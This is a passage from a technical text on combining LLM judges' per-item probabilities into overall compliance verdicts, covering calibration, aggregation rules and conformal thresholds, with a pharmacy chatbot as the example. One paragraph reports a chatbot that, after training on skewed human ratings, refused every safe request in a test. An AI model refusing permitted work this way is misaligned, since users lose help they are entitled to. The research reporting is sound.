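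Shared errors undermine this, because judges that repeat each other's mistakes look accurate. On the four datasets in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the Dawid-Skene model did between 1.3 points worse and 0.8 points better than a majority vote. Using labels to weight the judges by their measured accuracy added at most 0.2 points. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) replaces the independence assumption with a model of how the judges' votes depend on each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that learning which aggregation rule to use in each situation improved precision by only 0.24 points over a majority vote, though it was more useful when the best rule changed between the training data and new data.

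Successful systems often use a few labels anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that Weaver failed on their tasks until they used the ten labelled layouts to discard poor programs. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had a language model write 80 programs that compare two responses. They kept fewer than twenty per dataset, based on their accuracy on 500 labelled examples, and weighted those with a label model. The programs picked the preferred response 78.1% of the time, about as often as a language model with 13 billion parameters. The researchers also used the label model's uncertainty to decide which cases to pass to a language model.

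Label models don't suit the items of a policy, because each item is a separate requirement. A reply can satisfy item 1 and violate item 3, but a label model would treat the two correct but differing answers as an error in one of them. If the answers to items 1, 2, 4 and 5 tend to agree and the answer to item 3 doesn't, the model would give item 3 a low weight, even though an overdose alone makes the reply non-compliant. The pharmacy could instead use a label model to combine several judges' answers to each item, then combine the items by another rule.

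### Rare violations and missing rules

The number of labelled violations limits a fitted combiner more than the total number of labelled replies does. If 3% of the pharmacy's replies break the policy, 1,000 labelled replies contain about 30 violations, spread across five items. If only one reply in 200 violates a particular item, collecting 20 examples of that violation would take about 4,000 labelled replies.

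A team can save effort by labelling more of the suspicious replies, but must then correct the starting point b_0. Suppose half the labelled replies are compliant, compared with 95% of real ones. The odds of compliance are 1 in the labelled set and 19 in practice, so the team adds log 19, or 2.94, to b_0. This raises a compliance probability of 0.50 to 0.95. The correction is exact only if a reply's chance of being labelled depended only on its verdict. Writing artificial violations, as Mu and colleagues did, takes less work, but these may be more obvious than real ones.

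Rules that no labelled reply has broken are a greater danger. If every labelled reply has a probability near 0.98 on item 2, the data don't show how a violation affects the verdict, and a penalty on large weights pushes that item's weight towards zero. A later reply that breaks item 2 by telling a customer to stop her blood-pressure tablets could then pass. Kitch and Shah prove a related result, that a linear fit to unevenly sampled data can reverse the true importance of two criteria. It is safer to leave veto items out of the fit and apply them as fixed rules.

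Adding an item causes the same problem, because the old verdicts don't reflect it. If the pharmacy adds a rule that the chatbot must ask about pregnancy, many replies labelled "accepted" now break the policy. Reviewers have to check the accepted replies again before the team can fit a new combiner.

### Changing the judge

A fitted combiner is also specific to the judge whose answers it was fitted to. Gao and colleagues applied a tree fitted to one model's answers to those of another judge, Jev. The tree was right in only 47.9% of cases, while a tree fitted to Jev's own answers reached 64.4%. The second tree used a different set of questions, so refitting may not explain the whole gap. But the two models clearly differed in how often they gave each answer. On one question about the same 5,243 cases, the first model answered yes 199 times and never answered unknown, while Jev answered yes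 2,156 times and unknown 1,244 times.

Fitting can protect against judges that score on different scales. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), distorting the judges' scores lowered the share of variation that a plain average explained by up to 40%, while learned combiners stayed fairly stable, which the study credits to the correction they learn for each judge in training. That correction can't be relied on after the provider updates the model, or after a change to an item's wording or to how the judge reports its probabilities. The pharmacy should therefore keep its labelled replies, so that it can run the changed judge on them and refit the combiner.

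### Labels that follow the raters

A combiner fitted to verdicts also reproduces the habits of the people who gave them. When users were at risk of self-harm, some of Mu and colleagues' annotators preferred responses with a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. The mix of examples can also skew the results. In the first version of the human data, only a third of the prompts that deserved a helpful answer came with a poorly rated refusal. The chatbot trained on these ratings refused every safe request in the test, so the researchers had to add poorly rated refusals by hand.

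Reviewers who give a paper the same grade on every criterion can still give it different overall scores. Kitch and Shah fitted a single function to the reviews of a large machine-learning conference, which include grades for soundness, presentation and contribution. Using a simplified model of the process, they estimate that nearly 16% of decisions on papers would change if every reviewer combined the grades the same way.

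Random mistakes matter less than shared ones because random mistakes partly cancel out. In the study of multiple judges, random noise in the human ratings did little harm until it affected about 15% of them. Compressing the ratings into a narrower range did the most harm.

The pharmacy can find such habits by having reviewers label every applicable item as well as the whole reply. If a reviewer rejects a reply but marks every item as satisfied, either the policy contains a requirement that no item covers or the reviewer has added one. If the reviewer accepts a reply but marks an item as violated, the reviewer may be applying an unwritten exception. Either way, someone has to settle what the policy requires before using that verdict to fit the combiner.

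## How errors in item probabilities reach the verdict

When a judge gives wrong item probabilities, the aggregation rule determines how much the errors affect the overall figure. In the invented examples below, the doubts about the items are independent, so multiplying the correct item probabilities would give the correct overall probability.

### How much one item moves each rule

The *sensitivity* of a rule to an item is how fast the overall figure changes as that item's probability changes. With a sensitivity of 0.5, an error of 0.02 in the item's probability causes an error of about 0.01 in the overall figure. The table gives the sensitivity formula for each rule and its value for two items of the original pharmacy reply. P is the overall figure, and the weighted sum uses equal weights. The fitted model is the earlier logistic regression on items 4 and 5 alone, with weights of 0.5 and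 0.9.

| Rule | Sensitivity to item i | Item 4 (0.90) | Item 5 (0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Product of the other items | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Noisy-OR | Product of the other items | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Minimum | 1 for the lowest item, 0 for the rest | 0 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | P / (n × p_i) | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Weighted sum | w_i / total weight | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fitted log-odds model | b_i × P(1 − P) / (p_i(1 − p_i)) | 1.02 | 1.03 |

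If the correct probability for item 5 is 0.90 instead of 0.80, the product should be 0.739, not 0.657. The pharmacy therefore wrongly rejects the reply if its threshold is 0.7. The error doesn't change the verdict at a threshold of 0.5, because both products are above it.

The product's sensitivity to an item's probability is never above 1, and it falls as the other items' probabilities fall. If item 3 has a probability of 0.02, an error on any other item hardly matters, because the reply fails anyway. For noisy-OR, the table shows how the violation probability changes with v_i. A link strength of 0.5 on item 5 would halve the sensitivity for that item, to 0.41.

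The fitted model's formula contains two slopes. The first, 1 / (p_i(1 − p_i)), comes from converting the item probability into log-odds, and the second, P(1 − P), comes from converting the total back into a probability. The first slope is about 6 at a probability of 0.80 but about 101 at 0.99, so the model magnifies small differences between very confident answers. Raising item 4 from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the model's probability from 0.88 to 0.91, while the product of the two item probabilities rises only from 0.784 to 0.792.

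In return, the fit already corrects for the judge's usual errors, so they do harm only if its habits change.

### A small bias and a large mistake

Consider a policy with ten items and three ways for the judge to be wrong:

- **Shared bias:** every item has a true probability of 0.95, and the judge reports 0.97.
- **Missed violation:** one item has a true probability of 0.50, and the judge reports 0.90. The other nine are correctly at 0.99.
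- **False alarm:** one item has a true probability of 0.99, and the judge reports 0.10. The other nine are again at 0.99.

Each cell shows the figure from the true probabilities, then the figure from the reported ones:

| Rule | Shared bias | Missed violation | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.60 → 0.74 | 0.46 → 0.82 | 0.90 → 0.09 |
| Noisy-OR, probability of a violation | 0.40 → 0.26 | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.10 → 0.91 |
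| Minimum | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.50 → 0.90 | 0.99 → 0.10 |
| Geometric mean | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.79 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.90 |

The shared bias changes the product most because the items' proportional errors compound. Ten errors of about 2% make the product 23% too high. The minimum and the mean change by only 0.02, but they are no more accurate than the product. The reply has a 0.60 chance of complying, so the biased product is wrong by 0.14 and the biased minimum by 0.37.

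A shift of 0.02 in the mean is also enough to hide a whole violation on a fifty-item policy, because a bias of 0.02 on every item adds up to 1.

The missed violation raises the minimum by 0.40 and the product by 0.37, so at a threshold of 0.8 both rules pass a reply that they should have failed. The mean hardly changes because the item has little influence on it, and at that threshold it would have passed the reply even with the right probabilities. The false alarm makes the product and the minimum fail a good reply, while the mean falls only slightly, as it would for a real violation.

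Judges make confident mistakes of this kind. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers 62 test runs by AI agents, of which 52 had failed. The judging method G-Eval passed nine of the failed runs, including three with scores between 0.85 and 0.90. A second judge, using criteria learned for the task, caught those three and identified the criterion each had failed.

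### Why the product's error peaks at about twenty items

Suppose every item has a true probability of 0.95 and the judge reports 0.96. The product's error first grows with the length of the policy and then shrinks:

| Number of items | True product | Reported product | Error | Error as a share of the true product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.815 | 0.042 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.665 | 0.066 | 11% |
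| 20 | 0.358 | 0.442 | 0.084 | 23% |
| 40 | 0.129 | 0.195 | 0.067 | 52% |
| 80 | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 131% |

For a small error e on each of n items with probability p, the error in the product is approximately

n × p^(n − 1) × e

As a policy gets longer, n grows and there are more errors to add up, but each one has less effect because p^(n − 1) shrinks. The combined error is largest when n is about 1 / (1 − p), which is 20 items at a probability of 0.95 and 100 items at 0.99.

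Beyond the peak, the absolute error shrinks only because the product is approaching zero. With 80 items, the reported product is more than twice the true one. Neither figure would pass an ordinary threshold, so the verdict is the same. But if a team has lowered its threshold to suit a long policy, say to 0.03, the proportional error could change the verdict.

A team that knows about a shared bias can move the threshold to compensate. In the ten-item example, a threshold of 0.60 on the true product corresponds to 0.74 on the reported product. The correction depends on the number of items that apply, so one adjusted threshold won't suit every reply.

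### Random noise

Some errors change from one run to the next. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a test in which a judge assessed the same medical and science criteria three separate times. Any two of its verdicts on a criterion agreed about 95% of the time. If these changes are independent across items, two runs over a ten-item list would give the same ten verdicts for about 60% of responses.

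Suppose ten items each have a true probability of 0.90, and the judge's numbers scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.05 and no bias. The noise can be independent for each item, or it can push all ten up or down together:

| Rule | Without noise | Average with independent noise | Average with shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
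| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Independent noise in the item probabilities leaves their product right on average, because the average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages. Noise shared across items makes the product too high on average. If the judge reports 0.95 for all ten items half the time and 0.85 the other half, the products are 0.60 and 0.20, which average to 0.40. If it reported 0.90 for every item each time, the product would be 0.35.

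Independent noise lowers the minimum because the minimum is the probability of whichever item the noise reduced most. The lowest of ten normally distributed numbers is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, which gives 0.90 − 1.54 × 0.05 ≈ 0.82. With twenty items, the average minimum would be 0.81. So with a noisy judge, even the minimum penalizes long policies a little.

Item probabilities that are right on average can still produce the wrong verdict on a single reply. If the correct product for a reply is 0.35 and the errors in its item probabilities are independent, the computed product has a standard deviation of about 0.06. At a threshold of 0.40, about a fifth of such replies would pass when they should fail.

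Noise also biases reported probabilities near 1 downward, because they can't go above 1. If the true probability is 0.99 and the judge reports anything above 1 as 1, the same noise lowers the average report to 0.975. Over twenty items, the product would then average 0.60 instead of 0.82.

Averaging several runs reduces this kind of error. The average of four independent runs has half the noise, which would raise the expected minimum in the example from 0.82 to 0.86. Peng and colleagues found that majority votes over repeated runs of the same judge improved accuracy, more on coding records than on research reports. Three to five votes were enough for most of the gain.

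### A judge that never says more than 0.95

A judge that never reports more than 0.95 limits even a flawless reply to a product of 0.95^n, or 0.36 for twenty items. The table shows how many items a policy can have before no reply can pass:

| Highest probability the judge gives | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 22 | 10 |

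The minimum and the mean can still reach 0.95 however long the policy is.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes a similar error in forecasting. People list many stages that an outcome requires, give each a probability and multiply the probabilities, which can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that later happen. One cause is that people don't use conditional probabilities. The conditional questions described earlier fix that problem but don't remove the ceiling, because a cautious judge would cap its conditional answers at 0.95 too.

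Language models give some confidence ratings much more often than others. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) collected six models' ratings of their confidence in answers to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. For every model, three values made up at least 78% of the ratings. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of questions, two Llama 4 models gave 90 most often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68%. If the same pattern held for checklists, multiplying twenty ratings at each model's most common value would give 0.36 for GPT-5.2, 0.12 for the Llama models and 1.00 for Gemini.

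Reading every 95 as 99 would be the wrong way to fix the ceiling. GPT-5.2 was right on only 85% of the questions where it gave 95, and Gemini on 79% of those where it gave 100. A judge can be too cautious about clear cases and still overconfident on average, because it uses the same number for clear and doubtful ones. A team has to get the judge to give these cases different numbers before any correction can help.

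Changing the scale may help with that. Dai and Wang found that confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100, for every model they tested. But the shorter scale has no value between 19 (0.95) and 20 (1.00), and this matters when the probabilities are multiplied. For a twenty-item policy, the product is 0.36 if the judge rates every item 19 and 1.00 if it rates every item 20. The team would need to check what share of items at each of these two ratings are satisfied, and use those shares in place of 0.95 and 1.00.

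### How overconfident judges are

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the correct one of two answers and the wrong one has only a subtle mistake. GPT-4o was right on half the pairs. Its expected calibration error was 0.39 using its stated confidence, 0.45 using token probabilities, and 0.47 when estimating confidence by asking it ten times. The two best-calibrated models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, had errors of about 0.12. These pairs are hard by design, so the figures probably exaggerate how wrong a judge would be on simple yes/no items.

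Rao and Callison-Burch measured calibration error for something closer to an item probability. On yes/no checklists for chemistry answers and medical conversations, the classifier Jev had an error between 0.056 and 0.096. The Decider, a similar classifier from Perplexity, had an error of 0.084 on chemistry and 0.148 on the medical conversations, where its high probabilities were too high and its low ones too low.

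The smallest of these errors is nearly three times the bias of 0.02 in the ten-item example. If a judge overestimated by that much on every item, reporting 0.956 for ten items that responses satisfy 90% of the time, the product would be 0.64 instead of 0.35. This is a bad case because all ten errors are in the same direction. Calibration error measures only the size of errors, so some could be too high and others too low, and these would partly cancel. If a judge's high probabilities are too high and its low ones too low, its errors would cancel least on replies that look clean, because every item gets a high probability.

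*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline.

The direction of the errors is also hard to predict. Peng and colleagues found two common mistakes among leading judges. Some accepted partial evidence as full compliance, which makes p_i too high, and others added conditions that the item didn't contain, which makes p_i too low. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records but permissive on research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was permissive on coding records but strict about facts and formatting in reports. A team that measures a judge's bias on one kind of text therefore can't assume it will be the same on another.

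Telling the judge to be strict does not reliably improve its accuracy. On coding records, a prompt that demanded explicit and complete compliance raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B (the average of its accuracy on satisfied items and its accuracy on violated items) by 11.8 points but lowered that of Kimi K2.6 by 9.2.

In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of instructions in long conversations, all four judges were better at spotting violations than at confirming compliance. The researchers generated the test answers by telling models either to follow an instruction or to break it. Deliberate violations may be easier to spot than accidental ones, and a model told to comply may have failed, in which case the judge was correct to mark a violation.

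### When item errors change the verdict

Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of exact programs on ManyIFEval. The first two columns of figures give the share of responses that followed every instruction, according to each. The last column follows from the other two:

| Prompts | Programs | GPT-4o as judge | Most that GPT-4o can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five instructions | 0.574 | 0.815 | 43% of non-compliant responses |
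| More instructions | 0.213 | 0.657 | 44% of non-compliant responses |

With five instructions, 42.6% of responses broke at least one, but GPT-4o objected to only 18.5%, so it caught at most 43% of the non-compliant responses. On the longer prompts, 78.7% of responses were non-compliant and GPT-4o objected to 34.3%. The gap between GPT-4o's and the programs' non-compliance rates grew from 24 to 44 percentage points, but GPT-4o need not have become more lenient, because there were more non-compliant responses to miss.

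GPT-4o dates from 2024, and many of these instructions involve counting, which programs do perfectly and language models often do badly. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on 120 tasks in desktop software, such as editing a spreadsheet. It compared people's judgments with those of an LLM judge working from screenshots and a program that read the state of the application. Both automatic methods used the same checklist. The judge agreed with people on 92.2% of items but on only 95 tasks (79%), while the program agreed on 97.3% of items and 113 tasks (94%). The program's lead over the judge was 5 points on items and 15 points on whole tasks.

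Item errors don't always make verdicts much less accurate. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's judgments with those of three attorneys on 341 items across 45 answers to legal questions. The model agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4% of items and on 86.7% of verdicts, where an answer passes only if it satisfies every item. If its item errors had been independent, it would have judged every item correctly in only about 36% of the answers.

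Many item errors can't change a strict verdict, which is part of the explanation. An answer that violates three items still fails if the judge misses one of them. A single error can change the verdict only if it is a false alarm on an answer that violates no items or a miss on the only item an answer violates. Errors concentrated in a few answers also cause fewer wrong verdicts than the same number spread across many. With only 45 answers, the 86.7% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

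Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 partly because its errors were the most balanced. It wrongly accepted 5.6% of all items and wrongly rejected 7.0%, compared with 2.9% and 9.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the same overall agreement. They argue that one-sided item errors can compound when an answer must pass every item.

But balanced item errors don't produce balanced verdicts under a strict rule. The attorneys passed 67.7% of items, so GPT-5.4 rejected about 10% of the satisfied items and accepted about 17% of the violated ones. On a ten-item policy with independent errors at those rates, only 34% of fully compliant replies would pass, because the judge would have to accept all ten items. A reply with one violation would pass 7% of the time, since the judge would have to miss the violation and accept the other nine items. So most of the wrong verdicts on these two kinds of reply would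 be rejections of compliant ones.

A judge that almost never rejects a claim the answer contains can have the opposite problem of approving incomplete answers. In Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 0.1% of the claims that answers contained but accepted 10.4% of the claims they lacked. At those rates, an answer that lacks one claim gets a perfect score about one time in ten, and an answer that lacks two gets one about one time in a hundred if the errors are independent. The judge gave nine perfect scores, but only six of the 180 answers were complete. At least a third of its perfect scores were therefore wrong, although it was right on 95% of items.

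False alarms become the larger problem on very long lists. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected expert judgments on 2,464 criteria for 24 investment-banking tasks, with a median of 104 criteria per task. Experts found 66.3% of the criteria met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would be right about two thirds of the time. The paper therefore used an F1 score for finding unmet criteria, which is zero for such a judge. Its checking agent, Gandalf, scored 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash.

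A judge would get that score if it missed about 14% of the unmet criteria and if about 14% of the criteria it marked as unmet were actually met. On a typical task with 104 criteria, it would miss about 5 of the 35 unmet ones, but the work would still fail because the judge would catch the other 30. It would also wrongly mark about 5 of the 69 met criteria as unmet. If it made that second kind of error independently and at the same rate on perfect work, it would pass fewer than one perfect result in a thousand.

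People would also struggle with such a list. The two bankers who judged each criterion agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. A team with a long policy could similarly have a person recheck the items its judge flags when only a few of them keep a reply from being approved.

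## Why calibrated items can still give a miscalibrated verdict

Suppose a policy has two items, and the judge gives each item a 0.90 probability of being satisfied on each of 1,000 replies. Reviewers find that 900 replies satisfy both items and 100 violate both. The judge is perfectly calibrated on each item, because 90% of the replies satisfy it. But multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.81, while 90% of the replies comply with the policy.

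If two items are each calibrated at 0.90, the share of responses that comply with both can be anywhere from 80% (the Boole-Fréchet lower bound) to 90%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 81%, but checking the calibration of each item separately can't show whether that figure is right.

The product can be wrong even when the doubts about different items are independent within each reply. Suppose the judge gives item 5 a probability of 0.80 on 200 replies, and 160 of them satisfy it. On half of these replies, the judge gives item 4 a probability of 0.95, and 90% of that half satisfy item 5. On the other half, it gives item 4 a probability of 0.50, and 70% satisfy item 5. For the first half, the product is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, but the true probability of satisfying both items is 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86. The product is too low because 0.80 is the average for item 5 over all 200 replies, and replies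 with a high probability on item 4 satisfy item 5 more often than that.

### Averaging forecasts of one event

Statisticians have studied the similar problem of combining several forecasts of the same event, such as two weather services' probabilities of rain tomorrow. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) showed that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. *Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) extended this to numerical outcomes such as temperature and proved that the average expresses too much uncertainty.

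An example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, shows why. Two forecasters each give either 0.25 or 0.75, and the four combinations are equally common:

| Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Average | How often the event occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

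Each forecaster is calibrated. When forecaster 1 gives 0.25, for example, the event occurs either never or half the time, which averages to 25%. But when the two forecasts average 0.25, the event never occurs. Each forecaster has evidence that the other lacks, and averaging their forecasts doesn't combine that evidence. Averaging still works well in practice because many real forecasts are overconfident, and the uncertainty that averaging adds partly corrects this.

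Adding up overlapping evidence causes the opposite error. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) combined several language models' answers to each question with a method that treats their errors as independent. The combined answers had an average confidence of 0.991 but were right only 76.9% of the time.

Item probabilities differ from these forecasts because each one concerns a different event. The pharmacy's reply has to satisfy both item 4, at 0.90, and item 5, at 0.80. The average of those numbers doesn't estimate the probability that the reply satisfies both, so the theorem about averages doesn't apply to a product of item probabilities. Ignoring shared mistakes also tends to make combined forecasts of one event too confident, while ignoring positive links between doubts about different items tends to make the product of their probabilities too low. The theorem does apply if the pharmacy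 averages three judges' probabilities for item 5.

In both settings, the combined score is calibrated if the probabilities of cases with the same score average to that score, even if they differ from case to case.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado consider a combined score that retains all the information its inputs contain about the outcome. The true probability is then a function φ of the score alone, and the score is calibrated only if φ(s) = s for every score s that occurs. In their example, the score is an average that meets this condition but is miscalibrated, with φ(0.25) = 0, φ(0.50) = 0.50 and φ(0.75) = 1. Because the average has lost no information, replacing each score s with φ(s) corrects it completely.

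### Correcting the finished score

A function that makes this kind of replacement is a *one-input map*, because it uses only the finished score. A team fits it to responses with known overall verdicts. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers, a and b:

log-odds(corrected score) = a + b × log-odds(score)

The original pharmacy reply has a product of 0.657, or log-odds of 0.65. If the fit gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, the corrected log-odds are 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 1.255, which is a probability of 0.78.

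*Isotonic regression* instead fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. Suppose equal numbers of replies score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and 50%, 40% and 80% of them comply, respectively. Because compliance falls from 50% to 40% between the first two groups, the method merges them and gives both a probability of 0.45. Replies that score 0.7 get 0.80.

Isotonic regression can fit more shapes than Platt scaling but needs more data. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared these and other calibration methods on scores combined from many judges. Isotonic regression overfitted because the scores took few distinct values, and Platt scaling was the most reliable default. Beta calibration with a penalty on large parameters, which is more flexible than Platt scaling, did better on one dataset, and the paper recommends it when there are enough labels.

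A correction can make the score worse on new data. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado tested smooth, never-decreasing maps on a credit-risk dataset, using *log loss*, the average of −ln(probability given to what happened). The correction lowered the loss of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55, but raised the loss of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, from 0.52 to 0.63, and that of the average of the two models from 0.52 to 0.75. A map estimated from limited data can increase the expected loss, although the best possible map never does.

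Neither Platt scaling with a positive b nor isotonic regression can reverse the ranking of two replies. In the Platt example, requiring a corrected score of 0.80 is the same as requiring a product of 0.70. The correction helps a team choose a sensible threshold, but the team could have reached the same verdicts by moving the threshold on the product.

### Two replies with a product of 0.60

Suppose one reply has ten items at 0.95, and another has nine items at 1.00 and one at 0.60. Both products are about 0.60. If a shared cause links the doubts in the first reply, as with the misread abbreviation earlier, its true probability of complying may be 0.86, while the second reply's is 0.60. A map that takes only the product as input must return the same answer for both.

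If the two kinds of reply are equally common, the best single probability for both is the average of their compliance rates, 0.73. That figure is calibrated, because 73% of these replies comply, but it is wrong for each kind. With a threshold of 0.80, the map rejects the first kind, which should pass, and with a threshold of 0.70 it approves the second kind, which should fail.

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, split the Brier score into three parts that show how much a map can achieve. For these replies, the parts are:

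| Part of the Brier score | Before the map | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty that remains even with the right probabilities | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Differences hidden by the score | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Error in the score's average level | 0.017 | 0 |
| Total | 0.214 | 0.197 |

The hidden differences contribute the squared distance from 0.73 to each true probability, which is 0.13² ≈ 0.017. The error in level is the squared distance from 0.60 to 0.73, which also happens to be about 0.017. The map removes only the error in level.

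The error that calibration can hide is called *grouping loss*. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give the example of a calibrated cancer test that assigns a risk of 0.6 to a group of people, even though everyone in one subgroup could have cancer and only 20% of another. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado ran simulations in which they knew the true probabilities, and found that correcting the score removed nearly all of the miscalibration but left the grouping loss essentially unchanged.

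Reducing grouping loss requires more information than the score. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tested this on a language model that judged which of two answers was better. The paper's method corrects the judge's confidence using the score and a numerical representation of both answers' text. The paper measured calibration within groups, such as pairs where one answer was longer or came from the judge's own model family. The method had a lower error than maps that use only the score in all 14 combinations of dataset and group type. Giving the method each pair's group lowered the error further. Its guarantees are weaker for rare groups, which have few labels for estimating the error.

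These were preferences between answers, but the pharmacy could apply the same idea to policy verdicts. It could fit one map for replies with few applicable items and another for replies with many. It could also give a single model the product, the number of applicable items and the lowest item probability, and that model would be a fitted combiner.

### Correcting the items, the verdict or both

The pharmacy can correct each item probability before multiplying, correct the finished product, or do both. Suppose it has 500 replies, and all five items apply to each:

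| What to correct | Labels needed | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 2,500 item labels | Linked doubts |
| Finished product | 500 overall verdicts | Differences between replies with the same product |
| Items, then the product | 2,500 item labels, plus the verdicts | Differences between replies with the same corrected product |

If the items cover the whole policy, the item labels determine the overall verdict, because a reply complies exactly when it satisfies every item. A verdict of compliance also determines every item label, but a verdict of non-compliance doesn't show which items the reply violated.

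Correcting each item's probability before multiplying helps most when the judge's errors differ between items. Suppose the judge's probabilities are too high for item 3 (doses) and too low for item 5 (referrals). One reply gets 0.80 on item 3 and another gets 0.80 on item 5, with every other item at 1.00. If the true probabilities are 0.60 and 0.95, a separate calibration map for each item can correct both replies. A single map applied to the product can't, because both products are 0.80 and the map would give them the same corrected value.

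*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) took this approach with graded scores. Three language-model judges each scored diagnoses on four qualities, including patient safety. The researchers fitted a separate isotonic regression to each judge's scores on each quality, twelve in all, using 330 evaluations by an expert panel. The judges agreed much more closely after the correction. However, the corrections raised all the scores while the maximum stayed at 5, which narrowed the gap between the scores of good and bad diagnoses.

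Calibrating each item separately cannot correct for violations that tend to occur together. In the example that opened this section, both items are already calibrated at 0.90, so recalibrating them changes nothing and their product stays at 0.81. A calibration map applied to the product would raise it to 0.90. That map reflects how much violations typically overlap in the replies used to fit it, so the pharmacy has to refit it if the items or the mix of replies changes.

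To correct both the item probabilities and their product, the pharmacy should fit the item maps on one set of replies and the final map on another. The item maps fit their training replies too well, so the products would look more accurate on those replies than on new ones. Replies to the same customer message should stay in the same set because they often share mistakes.

The labels also have to match the figure the pharmacy wants. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares judges' scores with workers' ratings, warns that a score calibrated to an average rating is not the probability of passing a cut-off. If half the raters give a reply 6 and half give it 8, the average is 7, but the probability of a rating of at least 7 is 0.5. A map fitted to average quality ratings therefore doesn't give a probability of compliance.

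### Conformal thresholds

A team can use a *conformal threshold* to limit wrong approvals without treating the combined score as a probability. The threshold depends only on how a new reply's score ranks against the scores of labelled replies.

The simplest version uses n labelled replies that are known to be non-compliant. For a new reply, the team calculates

q = (1 + number of the n replies that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

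It approves the reply if q is at most a chosen limit α. With 99 non-compliant replies and a limit of 0.05, a new reply passes if no more than four of them score at least as high, since (1 + 4) / 100 = 0.05. If the new reply is also non-compliant and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and passing, or less if scores are tied. A limit of 0.01 needs at least 99 non-compliant replies, because with n of them q can't be lower than 1 / (n + 1).

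Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, used this method to limit how often a phishing filter flags legitimate emails, with a target of 1%. With scores from Claude Sonnet 4, an ordinary threshold chosen on validation data flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails, while the conformal threshold flagged 0.8%. The share of phishing and spam that the filter caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. Isotonic regression made no difference, because Claude gave only 11 distinct scores and the threshold stayed between the same two. The ordinary threshold may have done worse than necessary, partly because of how it handled tied scores. The validation data included 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance alone to explain such a large miss.

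A filter that uses a conformal threshold also catches less when its scores are coarse. With GPT-4o, which gave only ten distinct scores, the filter caught 56.4% of phishing and spam. When Bista and colleagues averaged three runs with random variation, the number of distinct scores rose to 105 and the filter caught 73.2%.

This version limits the share of non-compliant replies that get approved. The pharmacy may care more about the share of approved replies that are non-compliant, which can be much higher. If 500 of 1,000 replies are non-compliant, a 5% limit could let 25 of them through. If the pharmacy approves only 100 replies, those 25 would be a quarter of its approvals.

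Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, limit that second share. They split the labelled responses into a training set and a calibration set, then fit a score to the training set. For each new response, they calculate

q = (1 + number of non-compliant calibration responses that score at least as high) / (number of calibration responses + 1)

The calibration set now also includes compliant responses. Given m new responses, the method finds the largest k for which the k smallest values of q are all at most αk / m, and approves the corresponding responses. This last step is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to control errors across many tests.

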